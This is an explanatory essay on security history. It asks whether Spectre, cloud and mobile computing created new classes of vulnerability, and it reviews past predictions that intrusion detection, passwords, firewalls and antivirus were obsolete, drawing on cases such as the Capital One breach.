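A processor often has to wait for a value from memory before it can determine which step of a program comes next. Modern processors save time by predicting the next step and continuing from there, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work and takes the correct path, so the program's results are the same as if it had waited. Designers had therefore treated wrong predictions as harmless. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker could use them to read secrets.

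MITRE's *CWE-1420* illustrates the flaw with two lines of code:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 4096];
```

The first line is a bounds check, meant to stop the program from reading past the end of `array1`. Suppose the attacker can choose `x`, and a secret byte with the value 83 lies somewhere beyond the end.

1. The attacker supplies valid values of `x` many times, so the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
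2. He then supplies an `x` that points to the secret byte.
3. While the processor waits for `array1_size`, it predicts success, reads 83 and fetches position 83 × 4,096 = 339,968 of `array2`.
4. The size arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the result, but the fetched item stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.
5. The attacker measures how quickly each of the 256 possible positions in `array2` responds. Position 339,968 is the fastest, so the secret is 83.

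Spectre is a family of such flaws, in which *SoK* (2021), a study of software defences, includes mispredictions of data as well as of the program's path. Meltdown, disclosed at the same time, involves a related shortcut, in which the processor executes instructions out of order. An attacker's own program could read protected memory because the processor used the data before enforcing the ban on reading it. *An abstract semantics of speculative execution for reasoning about security vulnerabilities* (2020) distinguishes Spectre, which may exploit the victim's code, from Meltdown, which exploits only features of the processor.

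One test is whether the cause differs from that of any older class. Constable, a security researcher at Intel Labs, compared the Spectre variant above with four existing CWE entries and found that none fitted. The first covered only cases where the processor undermines a security check, but Spectre can exploit other conditions too. The second concerned the hardware's own logic for security checks and errors. The third required the attacker and victim to share hardware resources, but researchers had carried out the attack over a network. The fourth implied that the processor should erase its traces, which is often impractical. Intel proposed a new entry at the end of 2021, and two years of work with MITRE and other chip companies led to four new entries.

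A gap in a catalogue is weak evidence by itself, since the catalogue may simply have been incomplete. This gap also lasted for years after the attacks were public. Constable's reasons are more persuasive because they concern the mechanism, although part of that mechanism was old. Landwehr and colleagues noted in 1994 that sharing hardware efficiently can create covert channels, which are paths for information that the designers did not intend. Kocher and colleagues themselves describe Spectre as a combination of earlier attack methods. Spectre was new in that it leaked data the program would never have read if the processor had followed its instructions exactly.

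Meltdown also resembles an older kind of vulnerability. Constable traces one of the new entries, which covers the reading of protected data, to a race between accessing data and checking permission. An analyst from the RISOS project would have found that kind of race familiar, but this one took place inside the processor, where an application programmer could not put the two steps in the right order.

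Spectre's result is clearest on the test of assumptions. Kocher and colleagues list the defences that had relied on discarded work being harmless: process separation by the operating system, program isolation in containers, automated code analysis, and even existing protections against cache timing attacks. Billions of devices with Intel, AMD and ARM processors were vulnerable.

The known remedy also failed, since the code above contains a correct bounds check and still leaks the secret. Google's Chrome browser had relied on the programming language to keep a website's code away from other data in the same process. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and Tebbi (2019), who worked at Google, found that untrusted code could read all the memory in its address space, the region of memory that one process can use. They concluded that no known software fix could comprehensively restore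 this protection on existing hardware, and Chrome moved to separating code by process.

That was an old control in a new place. MITRE rates it highly effective for this purpose, although process separation was among the defences that Spectre weakened. Alternatively, a developer can insert an instruction that makes the processor wait, but using it everywhere would slow programs considerably. A chip designer can also block leaks through the cache, but information may escape through other parts of the processor.

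Detection methods also did badly. A reviewer would have approved the two lines. MITRE notes that publicly available analysis tools find only some of the vulnerable code and may raise false alarms. Software can report whether a processor has a known weakness of this kind, but that does not help with unknown ones.

### What a claim of novelty must show

Someone who claims to have found a new class should start by naming the closest old one, with classes defined narrowly enough that each has its own remedy. They then need to show that the new flaw has a different cause and remains exploitable even when the old remedy is properly applied. Format string bugs meet this standard when compared with buffer overflows, as does Spectre when compared with missing bounds checks. The claim fails if critics can name a more similar old class whose remedy does work.

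Under this standard, a new class can include flaws that have a precedent or a simple fix. Spectre counts even though its leak through the cache was familiar, and so do format string bugs, which a few extra characters can repair. Broken assumptions and failed detection are better guides to how much existing work needs to be reviewed. Format string bugs sent developers searching for faulty calls, while Spectre led Google to change how its browser isolates websites.

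The age of a technology does not determine whether a vulnerability in it belongs to a new class. C was decades old when format string bugs became known, and processors had used speculative execution for more than twenty years before Spectre. Conversely, the FFmpeg flaw that Microsoft's red team found in a new AI product was of an old kind.

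## What cloud and mobile computing changed

Cloud computing means renting servers and storage from a provider over the internet instead of owning them. If the web shop moves to the cloud, its database runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that usually shares a physical one with other customers' virtual machines. A program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. Businesses have been moving to the cloud since the late 2000s, and smartphones have been common for about as long, so early claims about both technologies can now be compared with what happened.

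### Old problems and new controls in the cloud

Companies were renting out computing power in the 1960s, before it was called "cloud" computing. Tymshare, where Hardy found the confused deputy problem, was one of several that let many customers run programs on one mainframe, an arrangement called time-sharing. In the 2011 position paper *A New Perspective on Providing Cloud Computing Security*, Matrawy, Liem and colleagues cite Chen, Paxson and Katz for the claim that some reported cloud problems date back to the time-sharing era. They add that many other problems then under discussion were not specific to the cloud either.

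Matrawy and colleagues still name two properties of the cloud that create distinct problems. The first is outsourcing, which puts the shop's data on machines its staff do not control. The shop's accounting application may belong to one company, run on a second company's platform and use a third company's virtual machines, and the shop has to trust all three. The second is multi-tenancy, in which several customers share one physical machine. They credit Chen, Paxson and Katz with the point that a tenant's activity needs protection as well as its data. A rival on the same machine who can tell when the shop is busy learns something about its sales without reading its records. The 2010 paper therefore supports both sides of the argument.

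*How the Cloud Is Different for Security*, a 2013 paper from the research firm Securosis, argues that the real differences are abstraction and automation. Abstraction means that software pools the physical servers, disks and networks and divides them up on demand. Automation means that a customer's program can request a server through an API, a set of commands that one program can send to another, and receive it without the involvement of a human administrator. The paper treats outsourcing and shared machines as risks that specialists already know how to manage.

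A snapshot is a near-instant copy of everything on a virtual disk, taken while the server keeps running. An administrator can use one to recover the shop's database or to study a break-in. But in a public cloud, a single API call can make the snapshot public, and Securosis estimates that an attacker could copy an entire data centre and publish it with about ten lines of code. To steal the same data from the old server room, a thief would have had to carry out the disks or copy them over the network.

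Anyone who holds a cloud administrator's credentials can create, copy or delete the company's servers, storage and networks from anywhere, because the provider accepts commands over the internet and they don't pass through the company's own firewall. According to Securosis, administrators' tools typically kept these credentials where other programs on the same workstation could read them. Many organisations also failed to divide rights among their administrators, so a company could lose its whole infrastructure through one infected laptop. Most clouds kept no log of the commands.

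Automation can also leave gaps in routine vulnerability scans. If the cloud launches extra servers during a sale and deletes them an hour later, the scans may miss them. But the same automation lets the shop replace an unpatched server with a fresh, updated copy instead of repairing it. The cloud platform also has to track every server in order to run it, so a short program can list them all. Williams complains that companies lack a complete list of their own machines, but such a list is easier to produce in the cloud than in a traditional data centre.

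Securosis makes a good case that the cloud needs different controls, but its examples do not show a new class of vulnerability. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege already covers an administrator with rights over everything. Defenders must apply it to new objects, because permission to publish a snapshot now matters as much as the lock on the server-room door.

### The Capital One breach

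In March 2019, an intruder copied a huge store of credit card applications from Capital One, an American bank that rented servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, an FBI agent's sworn account, describes a file that the intruder left on GitHub with the code for three commands:

1. The first obtained security credentials for an account that belonged to the bank's firewall.
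2. The second used that account to list the bank's buckets, which are storage folders in the cloud. The file named more than 700.
3. The third copied the contents of those buckets that the account had permission to read.

Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) explains how the first command obtained credentials. The bank used ModSecurity, a web application firewall, which inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. On AWS, an internal "metadata service" gives servers temporary credentials for using other parts of the cloud. The intruder could not reach that service directly, but the misconfigured firewall relayed her request to it, and she received the firewall's credentials.

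This is server-side request forgery, the same kind of flaw that Microsoft's red team found in a video-processing service. It also resembles the confused deputy, because the firewall used its access to the internal network on behalf of an outsider. Krebs on Security describes the methods as well understood for years. Old remedies would have worked. A correctly configured firewall would not have relayed the request. Narrower permissions would have made the stolen credentials much less useful, and a firewall has no obvious need to read credit card applications.

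The cloud made a successful request forgery more valuable to an attacker. In Microsoft's case, the attacker gained a route to internal machines and might have needed a further flaw to take anything from them. At Capital One, one forged request produced working credentials for the bank's storage. Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, told Krebs on Security that little about AWS would have warned a non-specialist of this danger. He called request forgery the most serious vulnerability facing organisations that use public clouds, and he blamed the providers for making its impact worse. He wanted AWS to require extra identifying information in every request to the metadata service, as Google's cloud already did. This would usually stop an attacker who can choose only the address that a firewall contacts.

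Amazon replied that a misconfigured firewall had caused the intrusion, not the underlying infrastructure or its location. That is a fair account of the immediate cause, but Google's design shows that a provider can limit the damage from the same mistake, and Wiz's *Capital One incident March 2019* notes that AWS later added a second version of its metadata service. Capital One was not unusually careless. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's 2022 press release *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, built a tool that scanned AWS for misconfigured accounts and used it to take data from more than 30 organisations. The Capital One breach affected more than 100 million people in the United States, and the company paid an $80 million fine and $190 million to settle customers' lawsuits.

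The case also bears on the complaint about missing logs. Capital One had logs that recorded the intruder's commands, but they did not stop the theft. The intruder copied data on 22 March, and the bank learned of it on 17 July, when a stranger emailed to report the file on GitHub. Martini notes that the firewall's account did not normally list buckets, so an alert for that command might have exposed the theft almost four months earlier. Once the bank looked, it worked out what had happened very quickly, and Securosis thought it had probably used CloudTrail, Amazon's log of API commands.

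Inexperience is one reason old flaws return in new settings. Rich Mogull, who founded a cloud security company, told Krebs on Security that the people who move a company into the cloud are often software developers with too little security training for the job. He thought he could secure a company better and more easily in the cloud than in its own data centre, but only after a period of learning.

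### Sharing a machine with an attacker

If the cloud did create a new class of vulnerability, multi-tenancy is a likely place to find it. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) asked whether a stranger could deliberately rent a virtual machine on the same physical computer as a chosen victim, and what he could learn from there. They tested this on EC2, Amazon's server rental service, and set aside dishonest providers and ordinary software flaws as known threats.

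The researchers first mapped EC2's internal network addresses. At the time, EC2 offered three zones in the United States and five sizes of virtual machine, and they launched 20 machines in each of the 15 combinations. Amazon had assigned the addresses in regular blocks, so an attacker could tell from a victim's address which zone and size to rent.

Next, Ristenpart and colleagues needed a way to tell whether two virtual machines were neighbours on the same physical computer. Each computer had a privileged virtual machine that handled network traffic for all the others, so neighbours' traffic passed through the same address. They checked this method with pairs of their own machines. One machine in each pair sent the other a five-bit message as a pattern of delays, which it created by reading heavily from their shared disk. Of 62 transmissions between apparent neighbours, 60 succeeded and the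 other two each had one wrong bit.

Over 18 days, 1,785 attacking machines rented without a specific target landed on the same physical computers as 141 of 1,686 public web servers, or 8.4 percent. A targeted attack did much better, because Amazon tended to place newly launched machines on the same few computers. Ristenpart and colleagues launched their own victim machine, waited up to five minutes and then launched 20 attacking machines. In 12 of 30 trials, or 40 percent, an attacking machine landed on the victim's computer. The rate was about the same two days after the victim's launch. Small machines cost ten cents an hour, so 20 cost two dollars an hour. The method also worked against demonstration servers run by two companies, although later attempts on one of them failed.

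Sharing a machine with a victim helps an attacker only if information leaks between them. The attacker fills the processor's cache with data, lets the victim run and then measures how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads mean that the victim's work has pushed some of the data out. On EC2, these timings were enough to distinguish a neighbouring website with no visitors from one receiving 50, 100 or 200 requests a minute. On a similar machine in their laboratory, Ristenpart and colleagues detected individual keystrokes, missing about 5 percent. They timed the keystrokes precisely enough for a known method of recovering passwords from typing rhythm. They did not steal any encryption keys, and thought that would be harder on EC2 than on an ordinary shared computer.

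The closest older class is the leak between two programs on one computer, which has the same cause. Ristenpart and colleagues took their method of measuring the cache from earlier work on such leaks. The known countermeasures were still costly or incomplete, and they still depended on anticipating every channel. The recommended remedy was to let customers pay for physical machines that they share with nobody, which would also have worked on a mainframe. The comparison with time-sharing fits the flaw well but the attacker less well, because a cloud customer could spend two dollars to search a building full of computers for a particular rival. A Tymshare customer could share a computer with a rival but could not search for one that way.

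### How attackers got into cloud systems in 2025

Experiments show only what is possible, so finding out what attackers do requires incident data. Google publishes figures on customers of its own cloud and on cases that Mandiant, its incident-response business, investigates on any company's platform. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) covers both for the second half of 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant investigations in 2025, and SecurityWeek reported the *M-Trends* breakdown for cloud cases.

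| First way in | Google Cloud customers, July–December 2025 | Mandiant cloud cases, July–December 2025 | Mandiant cloud cases, all of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 44.5% | 2% | 6% |
| Stolen, weak or missing credentials | 27.2% | 21% | 16% |
| Misconfiguration | 21% | 7% | not given |
| Compromised third party | not given | 21% | 17% |
| Voice phishing | not given | 17% | 23% |
| Email phishing | not given | 12% | 15% |
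| Malicious insiders | not given | 7% | 14% |

In voice phishing, an attacker phones someone and talks them into helping, for instance by posing as an employee so that the IT help desk resets a password. Google Cloud classes voice phishing, stolen credentials and similar methods as identity problems, and finds such problems behind 83 percent of Mandiant's cases in the second half of the year.

The first column differs greatly, probably because it describes different victims. It covers flaws in programs that customers installed on rented servers and did not patch. The attackers ranged from spies to opportunists who wanted free computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Mandiant's cases come from organisations whose incidents were serious enough to need an investigation, and some involve online services such as Salesforce, where the customer has no server to patch.

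The share of software flaws in the first column had risen sharply from 2.9 percent in the first half of the year. Google suggests that its secure default settings may have closed the easier routes for attackers. That may be true, but the company has an interest in this explanation, and the sample seems to have been small. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* for the first half reports 47.1 percent for credentials, 29.4 percent for misconfiguration and 11.8 percent for exposed interfaces, which match 16, 10 and 4 incidents out of 34. The 2.9 percent would then represent a single incident.

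None of the main causes in the three columns is a kind of flaw unique to the cloud, which favours the continuity view. But the mix of causes has changed. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, software exploits were the most common way in, at 32 percent, followed by voice phishing at 11 percent, according to Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026). In the cloud cases, voice phishing came first and exploits accounted for only 6 percent. Securosis warned in 2013 that cloud credentials could control a whole data centre, and attackers now target the people and companies that hold such credentials.

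### Phones: the same bugs and a different attacker

Specialists had a similar argument about smartphones. In *When Mobile is Harder Than Fixed (and Vice Versa)*, Oberheide and Jahanian (2010) complained that some researchers copied desktop defences onto phones without thought, while others claimed that phones needed fundamentally new techniques. They wrote, "The truth, we believe, lies in between."

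Antivirus software was their example of a defense that transferred poorly to mobile devices. The common antivirus program ClamAV needed 57 seconds just to load its list of known malicious software on a Nokia N800, a handheld internet device, and used up to 40 megabytes of memory. They considered it infeasible to run more advanced methods, which watch how programs behave, on the devices of the day. One alternative was to send suspicious files to a server for analysis.

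A second example is address space layout randomisation, a defence against buffer overflows, which were already a decades-old flaw. It places the parts of a program at random positions in memory so that an attacker does not know where they are. Phones of the time used 32-bit memory addresses, which left few positions to choose from. Many phones also restarted crashed apps automatically to avoid interrupting the user, and this convenience weakened the defence by giving the attacker another guess.

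Both obstacles came from the hardware and software of 2010, and more powerful phones with larger address spaces could overcome them. These obstacles alone therefore don't establish lasting novelty. In *Mobile Security*, an article from the research institute SRI, Saïdi and Gehani (2013) argue that mobile computing "differs fundamentally from its precursors" and that its security challenges are "commensurately novel". They point to the private data on phones, the growing number of sensors, the mixing of work and personal use, and manufacturers' tight control over the devices.

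Saïdi and Gehani's list of attacks is much more familiar. The most dangerous ones, they suggest, exploit flaws in the older operating systems that phones inherited, such as the Linux kernel inside Android. Android also suffered from confused deputies. For example, an app without permission to use the network could send out the user's data by getting the web browser to open an address that contained it. They show convincingly that phones hold more to steal and are harder for outsiders to defend, but neither makes the flaws new.

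Wallach (2017), in *What, exactly, is different or new about mobile security?*, reached a similar conclusion about phone hardware. A phone contains many small computers besides its main processor, in components such as the Wi-Fi chip and the memory card, and each runs its own software. Wallach found "all the same attack types" there, including buffer overflows, which programmers had known about since at least the 1980s. These chips often lacked defences that were standard elsewhere, which Wallach attributed to weak competitive pressure on their makers. On one Wi-Fi chip, an attacker could write code to any page of memory and run it. The attacker could reach the chip by radio and then move on to the main operating system.

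Wallach saw more change in the threat model, the assumptions about who might attack and what they can do. A phone's owner may lose it, or the police may seize it, so designers have to consider an attacker who is holding the device. His example was a San Bernardino gunman's iPhone, which the FBI wanted to unlock after the 2015 shooting. He also asked who should protect the user when the chip maker, phone maker, operating system developer and cloud services all play a part, and a government may try to compel one of them to help it. The owner still needs the same confidentiality, but the designer can no longer rely on a locked office to provide part of it.

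### App isolation, signing and app stores

The other unfamiliar attacker was an app the user had installed on purpose. Felt, Finifter and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Mobile Malware in the Wild*, used antivirus companies' records to collect all known malware (malicious software) that had spread on three phone systems between January 2009 and June 2011. They found 46 pieces: 24 for Symbian, 18 for Android and 4 for the iPhone's iOS. Only four used a root exploit, which uses a flaw in the operating system to gain full control of the phone. Phone owners had originally published those exploits to customise their own devices.

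Most of the malware had simpler purposes. Twenty-eight pieces collected information about the user, and 24 ran up charges by sending text messages to premium-rate numbers. Desktop malware had run up charges in a similar way in the 1990s, by dialling premium-rate numbers through a modem. On Android and Symbian, an app with the right permission could send such messages without the user noticing, whereas iOS required the user to confirm them. Felt and colleagues proposed that Android and Symbian also require confirmation for messages to premium-rate numbers. They checked 956 legitimate Android apps and found that only six would trigger the prompt.

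A desktop program traditionally ran with all the authority of the person who started it, so a malicious game could read that person's bank statements. Phone makers changed this arrangement with three controls:

- **App isolation**, or sandboxing, keeps each app away from the others' data and from the rest of the system. Android gives every app its own user ID, a mechanism that older systems used to separate people on a shared computer. If an attacker takes over the browser, a separate banking app may remain safe.
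- **Signing** attaches a cryptographic signature to an app, so the phone can check who issued it and that nobody has altered it since.
- **App stores** give the platform's owner a chance to review apps before release. The owner can also remove a malicious app from every phone at once, a power that desktop software makers had generally lacked.

The platforms adopted these controls to different degrees. Oberheide and Jahanian rated the protection that five platforms offered in 2010. In their table, app delivery covers signing and stores, and permissions are the limits on what an installed app may do.

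| Platform | App delivery | Permissions | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | High | Low | Low |
| Android | Medium | High | High |
| BlackBerry | Low | Medium | Low |
| Symbian | Medium | High | Medium |
| Windows Mobile | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The malware survey provides a rough check on these ratings. The iPhone had weak isolation, yet Felt and colleagues knew of no malware that had come through Apple's store. All four pieces of iOS malware spread through a back door on jailbroken phones, whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions. Apple's review of apps before release may have made up for the weak isolation. Felt and colleagues offer another explanation, that iOS's confirmation rule may have made text-message fraud unprofitable on the iPhone. Four pieces of malware are too few to decide between the two explanations.

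Signing by itself proved weaker, because a signature identifies whoever holds the key but is little evidence of what the app will do. At least five of the 24 pieces of Symbian malware carried a valid signature from Symbian's own review service, and two more got around the process by registering victims' phones as test devices. A BlackBerry signing key cost $20, which a buyer could pay with an anonymous prepaid card.

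By 2013, according to Saïdi and Gehani, apps on all the leading platforms ran in sandboxes. Antivirus software on a desktop works by inspecting other programs, but on a phone it is also a sandboxed app and cannot watch what the others do. This restriction followed from the design, whereas the 57 seconds on the Nokia had been a temporary problem. Antivirus software was the main defence on the desktop but became a minor one on phones because another control now provided much of the same protection, even though malicious software was as much of a threat as before.

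Isolation does not prevent apps from asking for sensitive permissions and then misusing them, which is why Wallach spoke of "the death of app isolation". Advertising code inside free apps requested access to contacts, location and even the microphone, and some apps would not run if users said no. With the user's permission, an app can upload an address book without breaking out of its sandbox, and the operating system cannot check whether the user understood what they were agreeing to.

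## How past claims that a security control was obsolete turned out

Antivirus software became a minor control on phones, but phones still needed protection from malicious programs. People who call a control obsolete often fail to distinguish between a mechanism that no longer does its job and a requirement that no longer applies. A mechanism that fails, as the four-letter password did, needs a replacement. But if a web shop stops storing card numbers, it can drop the control that kept them secret, because it no longer has any to protect.

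Four well-known predictions from 2003 to 2014 are now old enough to check.

### Gartner on intrusion detection, 2003

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic for signs of an attack and alerts staff. An intrusion prevention system also blocks suspicious traffic. On 11 June 2003 Gartner, a firm that advises companies on buying technology, said that both were a waste of money and would be obsolete by 2005. Its analyst Richard Stiennon called detection systems "a market failure", and Gartner told buyers to spend the money on good firewalls. According to Bekker (2003), in *Gartner*, the firm complained that the systems raised false alarms and missed real attacks, needed constant monitoring, produced alerts that were exhausting to respond to, and could not keep up with traffic above 600 megabits per second.

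The complaint about false alarms was fair. *IDS and Gartner*, SC Media's review of the dispute a year later, reports that vendors said they had been working on the problem before Gartner spoke, which amounts to admitting it. But automatic blocking carried the risk of a mistaken block, which an alert reviewed by a person avoids. John Harrison of Symantec said that large banks feared such a block during "a million dollar second" of processing.

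The press release became known as the "IDS is dead" report. The full report, published that July, had a milder title, "Intrusion Detection Should Be a Function, Not a Product" (Dark Reading, *Was Gartner the IDS Market's Terminator*). By September Gartner was advising customers that they needed intrusion detection but not intrusion detection systems, a line Chuvakin quoted with amusement in *new tome in Gartner vs IDS saga* (2003). TaoSecurity Blog's *Gartner's New Take on IDS* (2003) reproduces the revised forecast that most large companies would detect intrusions inside their firewalls by 2006.

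Both sides had money at stake. The same blog post accused Gartner of stirring up controversy to sell expensive reports to frightened executives. Stiennon's loudest critic, Andre Yee, ran a company that sold a detection system, and the Pentagon was considering spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the technology. Stiennon briefed Pentagon officials in July 2003. He later told Dark Reading that the Pentagon removed detection systems from its priorities after the briefing, but a consultant who attended the same meeting said it had not.

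Gartner was partly right about the direction of change but wrong about the date. Fourteen years after the original deadline, Gartner's Lawson and Watts (2019) wrote in *Market Guide for Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* that firewalls "are absorbing" these systems at the edge of the network. Dedicated products also survived under a new name. Gartner's *Magic Quadrant for Network Detection and Response* (2026) covers twelve vendors whose products monitor traffic for anomalies and suspicious patterns. The payment card industry's standard requires companies that handle cards to use intrusion detection or prevention, as the PCI Security Standards Council confirms in *Is intrusion detection required if centralized log correlation is in place*.

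### Bill Gates on passwords, 2004

At the RSA Conference in San Francisco in February 2004, Microsoft's chairman Bill Gates said that over time "people are going to rely less and less on passwords". Pinsent Masons' *Have passwords had their day* also quotes his reasons, which were that people use the same password on insecure systems, write it down or choose something guessable. He set no date and did not predict that passwords would disappear. The stronger wording comes from ZDNet Australia's headline, *Gates predicts death of the password*.

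Microsoft had a product to promote. ZDNet Australia reported that the company was working with the security firm RSA on a Windows version of SecurID, which generates a constantly changing number. The user types that number alongside an ordinary password or PIN, so the product also relied on a memorised secret. eWeek reported that Gates was still complaining in 2006 about the number of things people had to keep track of when he demonstrated InfoCard, Microsoft's next attempt. Microsoft abandoned InfoCard, by then renamed CardSpace, in 2011.

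The best-known explanation for such failures comes from *The Quest to Replace Passwords* (2012), by Bonneau, Herley, van Oorschot and Stajano. They rated whether each of 35 proposed replacements offered each of 25 benefits fully, almost or not at all.

| Group | Number of criteria | Examples | The replacements compared with passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 8 | Nothing to remember, nothing to carry, easy recovery after a loss | Some better, some worse |
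| Deployability | 6 | Negligible cost per user, works with existing browsers and servers | All worse |
| Security | 11 | Resists phishing, guessing and leaks from other websites | Most better |

No scheme kept every benefit that passwords already had. To give Tom a device like SecurID, the web shop would have to buy it, post it, replace it if he lost it and change its own login software. Tom would have to carry it, perhaps along with one from every other shop he used. A password costs the shop almost nothing, and Tom needs no new equipment. Bonneau and colleagues concluded that modest gains in security rarely justify the expense and effort of switching.

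Their ratings are expert judgements, and they acknowledged that they defined some of the deployability criteria by what passwords achieve, which favours passwords. The criteria also have no fixed weights. A bank may care far more about phishing than about the price of a device, so counting the criteria each scheme meets can't show which is best.

Herley and van Oorschot developed the argument in *A Research Agenda Acknowledging the Persistence of Passwords* (2012). They thought that researchers had rarely established what a login method had to achieve in a given setting, and that passwords were often the best fit. They also thought that the belief that passwords were dying was itself harmful, because it discouraged efforts to help the nearly two billion people who used them. The two studies share two authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

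### How far passkeys have changed this

A passkey replaces the shared secret with a pair of mathematically linked keys:

1. When Tom registers, his phone creates the pair. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the shop.
2. When he logs in, the shop sends his phone a random number.
3. Tom unlocks the phone with a fingerprint, his face or a PIN, and it signs the number with the private key.
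4. The shop uses the public key to check the signature.

An intruder who copies the shop's database gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in. The phone also ties each passkey to one web address, so a fake version of the shop cannot obtain a signature that the real one would accept. Tom doesn't have to memorise anything for the shop or carry an extra device.

Passwordless login became easier to deploy because operating system makers added it to devices people already owned. In IT Brew's *Enterprises and developers play leading role in passwordless future*, Andrew Shikiar said that virtually every modern computing device could now support it. Shikiar directs the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, and his statement is about what devices can do, not how often people log in this way. In May 2025, Microsoft made new consumer accounts passwordless by default. By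 its own figures, 98 percent of passkey sign-in attempts succeeded, compared with 32 percent of password attempts.

Many websites that accept passkeys still keep the password as a fallback, so an attacker can try that instead. Attackers can also get around the passkey through account recovery, by voice phishing the help desk. So after more than twenty years, the headline looks wrong, but what Gates actually said has proved fairly accurate.

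### The Jericho Forum on the network perimeter, from 2004

Companies traditionally secured themselves by putting a firewall around their private network and treating what was inside as safer than what was outside. The Jericho Forum campaigned for companies to stop relying on this boundary, a change it called de-perimeterisation. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) reports that senior security managers at large corporations founded the forum, which lasted from 2003 to 2013.

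Simmonds (2004) argued for de-perimeterisation in slides for the Black Hat security conference, saying that companies already let email, web pages and encrypted traffic through their firewalls, so most attacks could come in the same way. He listed "removing / replacing your firewalls" among the things de-perimeterisation was not, but added that it might involve some or all of them. This left room for misunderstanding. In iTnews' *The engineer of change*, a Forum member said readers thought the group wanted them to throw away their firewalls and rely on strong cryptography, and "they thought that was baloney".

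The Jericho Forum (2007) predicted in its "commandments" that de-perimeterisation "will happen in your corporate lifetime", a deadline too vague to test. The commandments were more precise. One required every device to maintain its own security policy on an untrusted network, so a clerk's laptop should be as well protected in a café as in the office.

The founders bought security products for their companies and presumably hoped to persuade manufacturers to build what they needed. Simmonds said the idea was not "a sales opportunity". But people who worked for vendors later joined, including a board member from Clearswift, a security company. In Clearswift's *Quit while you're ahead*, that member explained that the Forum closed because most of its work had reached "the real world".

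That self-assessment is generous, but others also credit the Forum. Microsoft traces its version of zero trust partly to the commandments. A zero-trust system checks each request without trusting it more for coming from inside the company's network, which is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. Microsoft adds that network controls "still have a place" but can no longer be the foundation. So companies kept the firewall but stopped treating it as sufficient. Cloud computing strengthened the Forum's case, because administrators' commands to cloud services bypass the company's firewall.

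### Brian Dye on antivirus, 2014

In May 2014 Brian Dye, a senior vice president at Symantec, one of the largest sellers of antivirus software, told the *Wall Street Journal* that such software "is dead". *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)* (Hackett, 2014) quotes his next remark: "We don't think of antivirus as a moneymaker in any way." Dye was talking about antivirus as a business as well as a defence, and *Antivirus is "dead" says Symantec security head* (TechCentral.ie, 2014) linked his comment to falling antivirus revenue.

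Traditional antivirus software compares files with signatures, patterns taken from known malware. Criminals had learned to change these patterns. Krebs on Security (2014) pointed to "crypting" services, which disguise a malicious file so that scanners no longer recognise it. SiliconANGLE's *Symantec* (2014) reported Dye's estimate that antivirus programs caught about 45 percent of attacks.

Symantec stood to gain from Dye's criticism of antivirus software, its main product, because it was moving into services that respond to attacks, and the failure of the older product was a reason to buy the newer one. His criticism is therefore weaker evidence than an executive's criticism of his own company's product usually is. Dye's own figure also supports keeping antivirus software. If it stops 45 of every 100 attacks, removing it would raise the number that get through from 55 to 100, an increase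 of more than 80 percent.

Companies have kept antivirus software, usually as part of a larger product. Windows includes it, and businesses buy "endpoint detection and response" products that combine malware scanning with a record of what programs do, so that they can spot malicious ones by their behaviour. Payment-card rules still require anti-malware software. Splunk's *Updates to detection rules and reports by requirements*, a manual for monitoring compliance with those rules, includes alerts for computers on which the software is missing, disabled or out of date.

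### Controls that were retired

Other controls did become obsolete, including WEP (Wired Equivalent Privacy), the original encryption for Wi-Fi, introduced in 1997. WEP encrypted each packet with a shared key combined with a 24-bit number, which it sent unencrypted. There are only about 16.8 million such numbers, so a busy network running at 11 megabits per second used them all in about five hours and then had to repeat some. An eavesdropper could then compare two packets encrypted the same way.

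In 2001, Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir found a worse problem. Some of these numbers revealed parts of the key. *Breaking 104 Bit WEP in Less Than 60 Seconds*, published by Tews, Weinmann and Pyshkin in 2007, described an attack that needed only about 40,000 packets for a 50% chance of recovering a 104-bit key. The engineering body IEEE had already adopted a replacement in 2004, and the payment-card industry banned WEP from mid-2010.

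SHA-1 has taken longer to retire. It is a hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short fingerprint, in this case 160 bits. A digital signature on the fingerprint counts as a signature on the file, so nobody should be able to make two files with the same fingerprint. A brute-force search for such a pair should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In 2005 Wang, Yin and Yu described a method that needed only 2⁶⁹, about 2,000 times fewer. In 2017 Stevens and colleagues produced two different PDF files with the same fingerprint. By then the major browsers were rejecting website certificates that relied on SHA-1, but NIST has given organisations until the end of 2030 to stop using it entirely, 25 years after the first serious attack.

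Forced password changes were meant to limit how long a thief could use a stolen password. But people tend to make small, predictable changes, such as turning `parcel7` into `parcel8`. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), using old password records from more than 7,700 accounts at the University of North Carolina. Someone who knew an earlier password could work out a later one within five guesses for 17 percent of accounts. Someone who also had a copy of the password database and unlimited guesses could do so for 41 percent, in a few seconds per account. NIST advised against routine changes in 2017, and its 2025 guidelines forbid organisations that follow them from requiring any change without evidence of a compromise.

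In all three cases, the requirement remained after the mechanism failed. Wi-Fi users still need confidentiality and now get it from newer encryption. Signed files still need integrity, which newer hash functions help provide, and stolen passwords still need to stop working.

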